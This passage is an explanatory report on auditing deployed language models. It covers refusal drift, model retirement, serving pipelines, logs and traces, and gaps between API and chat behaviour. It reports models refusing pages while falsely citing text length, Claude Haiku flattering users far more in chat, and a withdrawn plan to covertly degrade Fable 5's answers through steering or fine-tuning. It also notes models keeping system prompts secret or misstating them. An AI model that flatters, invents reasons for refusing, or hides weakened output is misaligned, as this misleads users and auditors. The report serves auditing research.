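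When GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion rose as well, Dai and colleagues checked for chance by sending it four of the pages 100 times each.

| Page | In the regular runs | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (a control) | Not refused | 0 |

The third row shows why single queries can mislead. GPT-4.1 may have been refusing that page most of the time all along, and the system's earlier queries happened to be among the few it answered, or it may have started refusing only recently. Nobody sent the page 100 times in August, so nobody can find out which. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase, which seems fair.

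In 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals, the stated reason was the length of the text, although the model repeated hundreds of longer pages. From August 15, the system shortened pages refused for this reason and tried again, so GPT-4.1's figures from before and after that date are not fully comparable.

### Telling noise from change

To judge whether an endpoint has changed, an auditor has to know how much its answers vary when the same questions are repeated on the same day. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 changed its answer to 27% of opinion-survey questions between March and June. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's answers differed between runs, so most of the 27% was a real change.

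*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) turns this into a procedure. The auditor first compares two samples from the same model, where the difference should be zero, and then tries the test on models altered by known amounts. If the test finds no change, the auditor reports how large a change it could have missed. In the bank example, if 985 of 1,000 replies are right in March and 985 of another 1,000 are right in September, the 95% interval for the change extends about 1.1 percentage points either side of zero.

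Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it harmful. One of the models can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An auditor who tests only with reasoning on could miss a change that users with reasoning off will see. An auditor who doesn't record the setting could later mistake a different setting for an update to the model.

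If the score has changed and the March snapshot is still available, the auditor can rerun the audit on that snapshot. If it reproduces the March score, the change came from the newer version. If it now gives the September score, something else changed, perhaps a filter, the serving software or the auditor's own grader. The auditor can test the grader by rescoring the stored replies from March. A dated snapshot does not fully guarantee stable outputs, since the shifts that AI Watchman recorded came months after April 2025, the date of the only GPT-4.1 snapshot on OpenAI's retirement list.

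### When a model is withdrawn

Old snapshots do not stay available for long. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants, including chat versions. Preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI will shut down gpt-5-2025-08-07 and the alias gpt-5 on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. After those dates, outsiders will have no ordinary way to check what Dai and colleagues found about either model. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, but an auditor can't count on getting it.

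The toxicity classifier in the original 2018 model-card proposal belonged to Perspective API, which many platforms used to moderate comments. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) reports that Perspective is now deprecated and that platforms are turning to language models instead. The paper uses Perspective as a baseline in its audit of how eight newer systems treat reclaimed slurs. Once Perspective closes, other researchers can reuse the published scores but cannot run it on new sentences.

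Open weights partly solve the problem of repeating an audit, because anyone with a copy can keep running the model. But DeepSeek's refusals often arrived as an error code from its API, so a researcher who ran only the weights might never see them.

### The case for continuous monitoring

Researchers cannot go back and ask a past version of a model questions that were not asked at the time. For this reason, Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, want researchers to test models weekly or even daily and keep the replies. Scholars who later study whether chatbots affected an election will need a record of what the chatbots were telling voters. Metaxa is one of the researchers behind AI Watchman, so the article is partly a case for their own project.

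The main obstacle is the number of queries required. Metaxa and Engler recommend sending each prompt 15 to 25 times for a reliable result. With 20 repeats, AI Watchman's 3,121 pages would require about 62,000 queries per model in each round, or 1.6 million a year. A round with one query per page already takes about ten days. An auditor could reduce the number of queries by repeating only a small fixed set of prompts many times in every round and sending the rest once. This would provide a reliable baseline for at least some prompts.

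Metaxa and Engler also expect some companies to threaten researchers with legal action, as some social media companies have done. They ask legislators for a safe harbour to protect such research, and ask foundations and universities to share the infrastructure. The legal protection matters more for monitoring than for a single audit, because a company that blocks the researchers' accounts leaves a gap in the record that nobody can fill later.

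### What an audit record should hold

Whoever reads an audit after the model has gone has only the auditor's record. It should contain:

- The date and time of every request. GPT-5's refusals on abortion returned to their earlier level after about a week, according to Metaxa and Engler.
- The host, the endpoint name as the auditor sent it, and the snapshot, if the API reports one. An alias alone does not identify a model.
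- All settings, including temperature, maximum length, reasoning mode and system prompt, even where the auditor kept the defaults.
- The exact prompts. The dispute over prime numbers turned on which composites each side had chosen.
- The raw output of every call, with error codes. Chen and colleagues could separate formatting from programming ability only because they had the full replies.
- The number of repeats, and the result of a same-day comparison of the endpoint with itself.
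- The grader and its version.

Raw outputs can also be useful in ways the auditor didn't plan. OpenAI offered an older moderation service under the undated name text-moderation-latest. Dai and colleagues could date it to July 2024 because its results matched outputs that earlier researchers had saved.

A model card written at release describes the model on one date and usually omits several of these items. Lathia, who had worked at Monzo, a British online bank, made this criticism in *AuditBot* and proposed combining model cards with the status pages on which software companies report outages. A prototype tested Google's sentiment-detection API every week from October to December 2022 and found no change.

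Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new card with every release, but a silent update isn't announced as a release, so it doesn't prompt a new card. The bank can partly protect itself by buying a dated snapshot, checking that the card's 92% refers to that snapshot, and rerunning its own questions before it moves to the next one. The card will probably remain online after the AI company shuts the snapshot down, but outsiders will no longer be able to test its claims.

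## How do the services around a model change its outputs, and what do their records show?

A bank's chatbot can change its answers even if the bank buys a dated snapshot of the model, because other programs handle each question on its way to the model and each answer on its way back. Any of these programs can introduce a fault, and the records they keep may help an auditor find it.

### The path of one question

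Suppose the bank charges 35 dollars for an overdraft but only 20 dollars on student accounts, and a student types "What is my overdraft fee?" The question first reaches a gateway, which checks that the student has logged in and gives the request an identification number. A router might then send easy questions to a cheap model, hard ones to an expensive model and complaints to a member of staff. An input filter checks for attacks and removes private details such as account numbers, and a retrieval service searches the bank's documents for the page on fees.

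Another program joins the system prompt, the student's details, the earlier conversation, the page on fees and the new question into the text that the model will read. If the text is too long, the program leaves something out. The inference server, the machine that runs the model, turns this text into a draft reply. An output filter checks the draft, and a final program formats it for the student's screen.

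| Service | What it can change | Who runs it | What an auditor on the bank's website sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Whether the question gets through; it may also return a stored reply to an earlier question | The bank or its cloud host | Error messages and delays |
| Router | Which model answers | The bank; the AI company may have another router behind its endpoint | Usually nothing |
| Input filter | The wording of the question, or whether any model reads it | The bank, a contractor or the AI company | A refusal, but not whose filter caused it |
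| Retrieval | The facts in front of the model | The bank | Links to sources, if the website shows them |
| Prompt assembly | The instructions, customer details and earlier messages that the model reads | The bank; the AI company can add instructions of its own | Nothing |
| Inference server | The probability of each token, through quantization, sampling settings and software faults | The AI company or a cloud platform | Nothing; the bank itself sees a model name in the API's reply |
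| Output filter | Whether the draft reaches the student, and in what words | The bank, a contractor or the AI company | Stock phrases such as a referral to a branch |
| Formatting | Length, layout, links and disclaimers | The bank | The finished message, without the draft |

The order varies between real systems, and one program often does several of these jobs. In the notation used earlier, the input filter, retrieval and prompt assembly make up h, and the output filter and formatting make up g. A router that switches models changes Q.

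### Supply chains and cascades

The programs on this path belong to several firms. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe such arrangements as supply chains, in which organisations linked by flows of data produce a result that none of them controls alone. Each firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the accountability horizon. The bank may know which cloud platform its AI company rents servers from. The AI company knows that the bank is a customer, but may not know that the bank uses its model to quote fees to students. Assessing the risks properly requires knowing how the developer built the model and how the bank uses it, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no single firm knows both.

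The chain of services can also change from one request to the next. In one example, a service that detects a face in a video passes the picture to a second service that identifies the person, which may set off an alert in a third. If no face appears, the second and third services don't run. Identifying which of the bank's services handled the student's question therefore requires a record made at the time, because a diagram of the system shows only which services could have handled it.

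*Caught in the Cascade* (Neumann and Singh, 2025) uses the term "cascade" for the way one component's changes feed into the next. Its example is an imaginary mental-health chatbot. A user writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." The memory component adds the user's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, therapeutic guidelines frame the case as a workplace problem, and a safety filter escalates it as possible burnout. Testing the model alone would show that it can recognise distress, while testing the finished product would show the escalation but not how it came about. Neumann and Singh accept that escalating might be the right response, but argue that nobody can judge this without knowing how the components combined.

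Their later paper, *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, sorts what components do to a request or a model into five kinds of transformation:

- Augmentative transformations add information or abilities. Retrieval of the fee page is one.
- Behavioural transformations change how the model processes what it reads, for instance through a system prompt or fine-tuning.
- End-user contextual transformations add what the system knows about the person, such as past conversations and preferences.
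- Restrictive transformations remove or suppress something, as filters and refusals do.
- Presentational transformations change the format of the reply.

One program can do several of these at once. For example, when the bank's software assembles a prompt, it adds facts, instructions and the student's details in a single step. The paper treats routing, stored replies and limits on access as effects outside the five kinds. It is a position paper without measurements, so it doesn't show how often cascades cause harm. An auditor can still use the list to decide what to ask the bank.

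### Why testing each part is not enough

Suppose the retrieval service finds the right page, which gives both fees. The system prompt calls for one short sentence, so the model writes, "The overdraft fee is 35 dollars." The output filter finds no forbidden promise and lets the reply through. The student gets the wrong fee, even though every component would pass its own test.

Components that fail on the same inputs cause a different problem. Suppose the bank tests its two filters on 10,000 attempts to make the chatbot promise a refund, 1,000 of them in Spanish. Each filter misses 500 attempts, or 5%. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same attempt 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, which is 25 attempts. But suppose both filters learned mainly from English text, and each misses 400 of the Spanish attempts and 100 of the English ones. If their errors are independent within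 each language, the number of attempts that get past both is

1,000 × 0.4² + 9,000 × (100/9,000)² ≈ 160 + 1 = 161

That is more than six times the bank's estimate. In general, if two filters each miss a share p of attempts and their errors have correlation r, the share that both miss is p² + r × p(1 − p). Here r is about 0.29. An auditor who tested each filter separately would have measured both miss rates correctly but could not have found r. To find it, the auditor has to send the same attempts through both filters and record both results for each attempt.

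Cobbe and colleagues warn that statistical guarantees may not hold when firms combine systems, and that firms may have tested their parts against different threats. For example, if the AI company tested its filter on questions about weapons and the contractor tested the bank's filter on insults, neither test shows how the filters handle questions about refunds.

Testing the whole system avoids this problem, but doing so thoroughly takes many queries. If each of the eight services has only two possible settings, there are 256 combinations, and testing each with 3,000 queries would take 768,000 in total. The bank can reduce this number by telling the auditor which combinations its customers encounter.

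### What a system prompt can do

Companies can change a system prompt much faster than a model, because they only need to edit text. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) reproduces edits xAI made to the instructions for its "Ask Grok" feature within one week of July 2025. On July 9, xAI deleted a line that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims it could substantiate. On July 12, it added a similar line. On July 15, it removed an instruction about humour and vulgarity and added one against basing answers on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

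These edits are visible because xAI publishes the prompts. Most providers keep theirs confidential and tell the model not to reveal them. Asking a chatbot for its instructions is therefore an unreliable way to learn them, since it may refuse or give a false answer.

A model's output may depend on where information appears in its input as well as on what the information is. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 50 descriptions of people, such as "Christian", "socialist" and "union leader". They told the model who the user was, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and asked it to write 200 words about each group. A separate classifier then scored how negative each text was.

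For each described group, the researchers subtracted the lowest score across all users from the highest. For example, if descriptions of centrists score 0.7 when the user is a socialist, 0.1 when the user is a liberal, and somewhere in between for all other users, the range is 0.6. The researchers measured bias as the average range over the 50 groups. The table shows how much larger this average was when the user's identity was in the system prompt.

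| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the largest effect. When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, the model described centrists as people who often "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When the same information came from the user, the model described them neutrally as people with views from both sides.

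In a second experiment, the models ranked four candidates for a scarce resource in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants and disaster relief. Neumann and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. When the system prompt described the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the transplant candidates A, C, B, D and imitated a dialect. When the user's message gave that description instead, the model ranked them A, B, C, D and used formal language. The two orders agree on five of the six pairs, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. In every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku, explicit descriptions of the user moved the rankings further from the baseline when they were in the system prompt than when they were in the user's message.

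The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of position as cleanly as its title suggests. The published system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". The version with the identity in the user's message had no such instruction, so some of the difference may come from that sentence. The models are also from 2024, and the sentiment classifier has its own biases. The result is still relevant to the bank because real system prompts do combine facts about customers with instructions on how to treat them. If the bank's software puts "the customer is a student" in the system prompt, an auditor who types "I am a student" into a test message may be measuring something else, and needs the bank's actual template to test what customers get.

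### Three bugs behind one model name

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes infrastructure faults that made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025.

The first was in routing. From August 5, Anthropic's software sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. On Amazon Bedrock the share never exceeded 0.18%, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. Three auditors testing Sonnet 4 during that hour, each through a different host, would have tested noticeably different systems under the same name.

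Routing was also "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some users therefore got one bad reply after another while others noticed no problem, so their reports seemed to contradict each other.

The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the reply, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. It affected three models on Anthropic's own API for between four days and just over a week.

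In the third, a workaround for one fault hid another. In December 2024, engineers noticed that their software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. This exposed the second fault, in which a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. Whether the fault appeared also depended on unrelated details, such as whether the engineers had their debugging tools switched on. A test of the whole system before the rewrite would have missed it.

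Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. An outside auditor would have missed it too in mid-August. Of 1,000 separate requests, about eight would have reached the wrong server. If that server raised the rate of bad answers from 2% to 20%, those eight requests would have added between one and two bad answers to the usual 20. Chance alone makes that total vary by more than four in either direction.

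Customers learned the cause from public notices. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on its status page, the company had identified the root causes by September 12. It linked to the postmortem on September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared. The postmortem mentions no warning in the affected replies. The model name in the API's response would not have revealed the problem, since the misrouted requests presumably still went to Sonnet 4. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't check this from replies alone, because a deliberate cut in quality and a routing bug may look the same.

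### When a safeguard changes the model

The switches from Claude Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8 are deliberate, and Anthropic announced them when it launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Classifiers trigger them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect requests or outputs in a guarded area.

Anthropic had planned to limit Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models, including work on training infrastructure, according to the original system card. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes the passage, which says that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that no other model would take over. Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Zvi, reproduces the rest of the passage, which lists three possible methods: altering the prompt, adding steering vectors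 (numbers that push the model's activations in a chosen direction) and fine-tuning a small set of weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Researchers objected within hours, and some called the policy secret sabotage. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company reversed the policy by the next day and apologised, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests of this kind would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, like other flagged requests.

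An auditor with only an API would have been very unlikely to find the hidden version. It would have affected three requests in 10,000, and none from an auditor who didn't ask about training language models. A weak answer also looks much like an ordinary mistake. The public found out because Anthropic had described the policy in its 319-page system card, so in this case the document was more informative than the outputs. That passage is no longer in the card. The June 11 changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes that a previous version described the initial safeguards, but that version's wording survives mainly in other people's copies. Auditors should therefore save system cards as well as replies.

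Whether people learn of a switch now depends on how they reach the model. In Claude's own apps, where automatic switching is on by default, users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Requests about biology or frontier models currently go to Opus 5, while offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. The classifiers also read Claude's memory, attached files and search results, so something the user never typed can trigger a switch. Two people who ask the same question may get answers from different models because their files differ.

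On the API, switching is off unless the customer asks for it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the technical documentation, sets out what the customer's software receives:

- Without a fallback, a blocked request returns a normal, successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping, often with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". Software that looks only for error codes would count it as a success.
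- With a fallback, the response's model field contains the name of the model that produced the answer, and a separate block marks the point where one model took over from another.
- A list of attempts gives every model that ran and the number of tokens each one used.

An auditor who counts only the blocks that mark a switch can undercount the replies that came from the weaker model. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API can send later messages straight to the weaker model for about an hour, and those replies have no block because no model refused. A ten-message conversation that switches at the start may contain one block and ten answers from the weaker model. The auditor needs to check the model field and the list of attempts for every reply.

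All of this information goes to the bank's software. The student on the bank's website won't see it unless the bank displays it, and the bank can't investigate a switch later if it stores only the text of each reply.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count these cases. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, lets them name fallback models for Fable 5. Suppose a test has 500 cybersecurity tasks and the classifiers block 100. If Fable 5 solves 80% of the tasks it attempts and the fallback model solves 40% of the blocked ones, the score is 72%. Without a fallback, the score is 64% if the evaluator counts refusals as failures and 80% if the evaluator leaves them out. The first score measures the two models together, the second measures Fable 5 with its safeguards, and the third mainly measures the checkpoint, on only the tasks that got through.

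### Logs, request identifiers and traces

The list of attempts in Anthropic's API responses is a small example of the records that services keep. A log is a series of time-stamped entries that a program writes as it works, such as "14:02:07, question received" or "draft blocked, rule 12". Each service usually has its own log, and a busy service may write thousands of entries a second. To connect entries from different logs, the gateway gives each request an identifier, which every service copies into its entries and passes on. The entries with the same identifier, in order, form a trace of that request.

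A trace can show where a fault occurred when the reply alone cannot. Suppose the student complains that the chatbot quoted 35 dollars instead of 20. That error could have arisen in at least three ways.

| Record | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from the retrieval service | "Student accounts: 35 dollars" | "Student accounts: 20 dollars" | "Student accounts: 20 dollars" |
| Draft from the model | 35 dollars | 35 dollars | 20 dollars |
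| Reply on the screen | 35 dollars | 35 dollars | 35 dollars |
| First wrong entry | Retrieval | Model | After the model |
| Where to look | The bank's documents | The prompt and the model | The output filter or formatting program |

The earlier formula sums over all the drafts that could have led to a reply, so the auditor loses information about which one did. The trace records that draft, y′, along with the enlarged question h(x) and the final reply.

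But the first wrong entry doesn't always identify the cause. In the second case, the model may have misread the page, or the system prompt may have included an instruction to always quote the standard fee. The auditor can test this by sending the recorded prompt to the same endpoint many times, with and without that instruction. If the error rate falls from 60% to 2% without it, the instruction is the likely cause.

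Logs from many requests can also reveal a fault that no single trace would. In the routing example above, 1,000 test requests were far too few to reveal it. A million logged requests would include about 8,000 that went to the wrong servers. With the assumed error rates, about 1,600 of those would get bad answers, compared with 160 if they had gone to the right servers. Grading the replies and sorting them by server would reveal the difference. Sorting takes little work if the log includes the server, but grading may take much more.

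Some audit questions are only about the process. In *AuditMAI*, Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024) worked with companies on a platform that gives researchers access to health data if patients have consented. One of their audit questions was whether the consent check had run while the platform was collecting data. A medical study's published result would look the same either way, so only a record from the consent service can show whether the check ran.

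Waltersdorfer and colleagues define auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant evidence for answering specific questions about an AI system. They distinguish static evidence, such as design documents, from dynamic evidence, such as logs from the running system. They derived four requirements from the health platform and a second project, which extracts information from environmental permits. Someone has to identify the relevant records, the collection tools have to handle different formats, collection has to be automatic, and people without technical training have to be able to search the results. It makes sense to identify the records first, because information that wasn't recorded when the service ran can't be recorded afterward.

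Ordinary engineering logs often lack information an auditor would want. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 machine-learning projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It counted 5,733 calls to 20 software libraries that deal with privacy, fairness, explanation and security. Of these calls, 89.3% concerned privacy and 2.1% concerned fairness. Developers who calculated measures of fairness, privacy or explanation generally did not log them. If the bank's logs are similar, they will show how long each reply took but not whether students get wrong fees more often than other customers.

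The study is limited as evidence about companies because it covers shared code and not the private systems of banks, and a few projects with many calls could dominate the totals. Foalem and colleagues also surveyed practitioners about which measures to log, but got only 22 answers, a response rate of 0.8%.

### What weakens a trace

Traces often have gaps. An older program that doesn't pass on the identifier breaks the trace in two. If each of the eight services records 95% of requests, and the gaps are independent, only 66% of requests have a complete trace. Many companies also keep full traces for only a small sample of requests to save storage. A sample of one in 100 is enough to measure a common fault, but it probably won't contain the request that a particular student complains about.

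An auditor can check for missing traces by sending 100 requests through the website, noting the time and text of each, and asking the bank for all 100 traces. If every trace is there, the auditor can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that no more than about 3% of traces are missing overall. This works only if the bank treats the auditor's requests like everyone else's.

The bank also holds the records and can usually edit them. An administrator who wants to hide a faulty filter could delete its entries or change the stored draft. The auditor's own copies of the questions and replies can expose changes to those parts of the trace, but not to the steps in between. Copying each entry to an outside party as soon as a service writes it would make later editing much harder, though a service could still write a false entry.

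Complete records of what customers type also create a privacy risk. A bank's chat logs contain names, debts and account numbers, so the bank may delete them after a few weeks or mask the sensitive parts. If it masks every sum of money, the trace no longer shows whether the draft contained 20 dollars or 35. Anthropic had the same problem. Its privacy controls limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't reported, and this kept the engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. Waltersdorfer and colleagues conclude that recording everything is seldom feasible or sensible, so somebody has to choose in advance what to record.

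Even a bank with perfect logs can trace the student's question only as far as the AI company's endpoint. It can record the text it sent and the response it received, along with the model's name and any notice of a refusal. It can't see whether the AI company's router sent the question to the wrong servers, as happened with Sonnet 4, or whether a hidden safeguard altered the prompt. The AI company may have records of both, probably under a different identifier. Unless the bank has stored that identifier with its own, neither firm can easily match its records to the other's.

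The bank may also struggle to get the AI company's half of the records. Cobbe and colleagues point out that a customer usually depends far more on a large provider than the provider depends on any one customer, and that the contract is often take-it-or-leave-it. If the bank wants the AI company to keep its records and show them to an auditor, it would do best to ask before it signs, since the records of a disputed reply may be gone by the time anyone complains.

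## Does the API behave like the product people use?

An outsider without access to any logs can still measure the combined effect of a product's services by sending the same questions to the API and the product and comparing the answers. Researchers who did this with the best-known chatbots found that the answers often differ. Most published test scores come from APIs, but most people use a chat interface, so the scores may not describe the chatbot they use.

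### Seven chatbots through two channels

Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison. They tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini on nine benchmarks. Six benchmarks cover general abilities such as school mathematics and common sense, and for these they used a shortened set of 858 questions instead of the full 28,659. The other three test for social bias, specialist knowledge and flattery. They put every question through each channel five times.

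The team tried to rule out differences not caused by the channel. Their software waited until every chat window and API program was ready before submitting each prompt to all of them within seconds, so an update was unlikely to affect only one channel. Providers may route customers differently, so all requests came from one network, and all accounts with a provider had the same subscription. The team turned off memory and chat history, and started each run with a new browser profile. They also turned off web search and other tools. Gemini had no setting for this, so they added "Please do not use web search" to its prompts in both channels. The same program graded all the answers.

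Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat interface, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did worse in chat, by 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). The chat interface was also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in chat and 96.9% of the time through the API.

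Individual results vary widely around these averages. Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, the API scored higher than chat in 52, lower in seven and the same in four. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in chat on WinoGrande, a test of common sense in which the model fills a gap in a sentence with one of two options.

The largest gap between the API and chat was on AITA, a flattery test that uses posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each post has a flipped version in which the poster is at fault, and a model fails if it sides with the poster in both versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 27.4% of the pairs through the API and 55.8% in chat, a gap of 28.4 points. An auditor who used only the API would have reported about half the rate of flattery found in chat. AITA accounts for much of the overall result, since the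 average gap on the other eight benchmarks is about 2.4 points.

Systems can also rank differently through the API than in the chat product. Wang and colleagues ranked the seven systems on each benchmark by API score and again by chat score, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.52 across the benchmarks. It was 0.96 on the specialist knowledge test, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on the broad knowledge test MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%. A buyer choosing between two leading models is usually comparing scores that are similarly close.

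### Can API settings imitate the product?

If the gap came from settings that the API exposes, an auditor could copy the product's settings and keep using the API. Wang and colleagues tried this with system prompts, using publicly circulated copies for five of the seven systems. The API's run-to-run agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the 94.8% in chat, but the accuracy gap remained. According to the paper, the gap's average size, ignoring direction, went from 6.5 points to 6.4. The 45 results listed in its appendix average 3.8 points without the system prompts and 4.2 with them. The two sets of figures don't match, but neither shows a real improvement.

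The individual results show how unreliable the imitation is. The table gives scores in percent, and a higher score on AITA means less flattery.

| System and benchmark | API | API with copied system prompt | Chat interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, WinoGrande | 97.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, AITA | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AITA | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 88.3 | 63.0 | 91.3 |

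In the first row, adding the copied prompt reproduced the product's score almost exactly. In the second, it moved the score past the product's, and in the last two it moved the score further away. The copies may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real system prompts could explain more of the gap than this experiment suggests.

Sampling settings made even less difference. The team varied temperature and a related setting that limits sampling to the most likely tokens, testing four models on two benchmarks, HellaSwag and the bias test. None of the changes in accuracy was statistically significant. Changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect, of 2.2 points, in one of eight cases. But the largest gaps were on AITA and WinoGrande, which weren't tested here, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

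The study's main limitation is that the team could not confirm that ChatGPT and the API used the same checkpoint. If OpenAI served different weights in ChatGPT and under the matching API name, part of the gap would come from a difference between models. This weakens any explanation of the gap, but it matters less to an auditor who wants to know whether API scores predict the product's behaviour, because they don't, whatever the reason.

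The paper also describes one of its controls inconsistently. According to the main text, every question got a new chat, but according to an appendix, the 200 bias questions ran in a single session that kept the earlier conversation. When the team repeated this benchmark with a new chat for every question, two chatbots scored within a point of their earlier results, so the discrepancy probably didn't affect the bias scores much.

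### Gaps in both directions

Multiple-choice questions poorly reflect how people use chatbots. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* instead compared the API with the chat interface using its 14 simulated conversations, each 20 turns long. The researchers ran them with both ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Research assistants pasted every message into the chat interface by hand. Two of them graded each reply for helpful and harmful behaviour, scoring the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

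ChatGPT-4o referred the user to outside help about 40 times as often in chat as through the API, with average scores per turn of 0.81 in chat and 0.02 through the API. With only 14 conversations, the 95% interval for the chat score is about 0.1 to 1.5, so the true ratio could be between about 4 and 77 even if the API score were exact. ChatGPT-5 scored higher through the API (1.50) than in chat (0.85), though that difference could be due to chance.

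The channel also affects how much the newer model seems to have improved. Through the API, the score for harmful behaviour fell from 12.70 for ChatGPT-4o to 1.95 for ChatGPT-5, a factor of 6.5. In chat it fell from 7.40 to 2.26, a factor of 3.3. Testing only through the API would have overstated the improvement that ChatGPT's users saw.

One possible cause is routing. OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and the researchers found no indication that the API did the same. If ChatGPT did so during the test, some chat replies credited to ChatGPT-4o came from a different model. The API requests also went through the marketplace OpenRouter, which may have added other differences.

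Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, stopped using OpenRouter for that reason, after its scores differed by up to 10 points from those of the providers' own APIs. They asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility, from 0 to 100, of a claim that presents ethnic nationalism as evolutionary biology. All the models rated two control statements correctly, one well established and one long refuted. Their average ratings of the nationalist claim in February 2026 included these:

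| Model | API | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.0 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

Grok's score of 5.5 is the average of thirteen zeros, a 40 and a 42. Scarso and colleagues think the zeros were a malfunction rather than a judgement, because they came without explanation, while Grok's slower versions gave moderate scores. In November 2025, Grok's rating of the claim on the website was 71.7, close to the API's 74.8. That month, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to give a rating in all 15 runs on its website but answered 25 every time through the API.

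The study covers a single claim, with few runs on the websites. The researchers also set the API's temperature to zero, so some of the greater variety on the websites is probably ordinary sampling. But sampling is very unlikely to explain the difference between a steady 75 and repeated zeros. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) also found systematic differences in content moderation between the APIs and websites of Gemini and ChatGPT.

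### Why no fixed correction works

The API scores in the study by Wang and colleagues are 3.4 points too high on average, but subtracting 3.4 from all 63 scores would reduce the average error only from 3.7 points to 3.4, and would make 28 of them less accurate. Even this test favors the correction, because the 3.4 comes from the same data.

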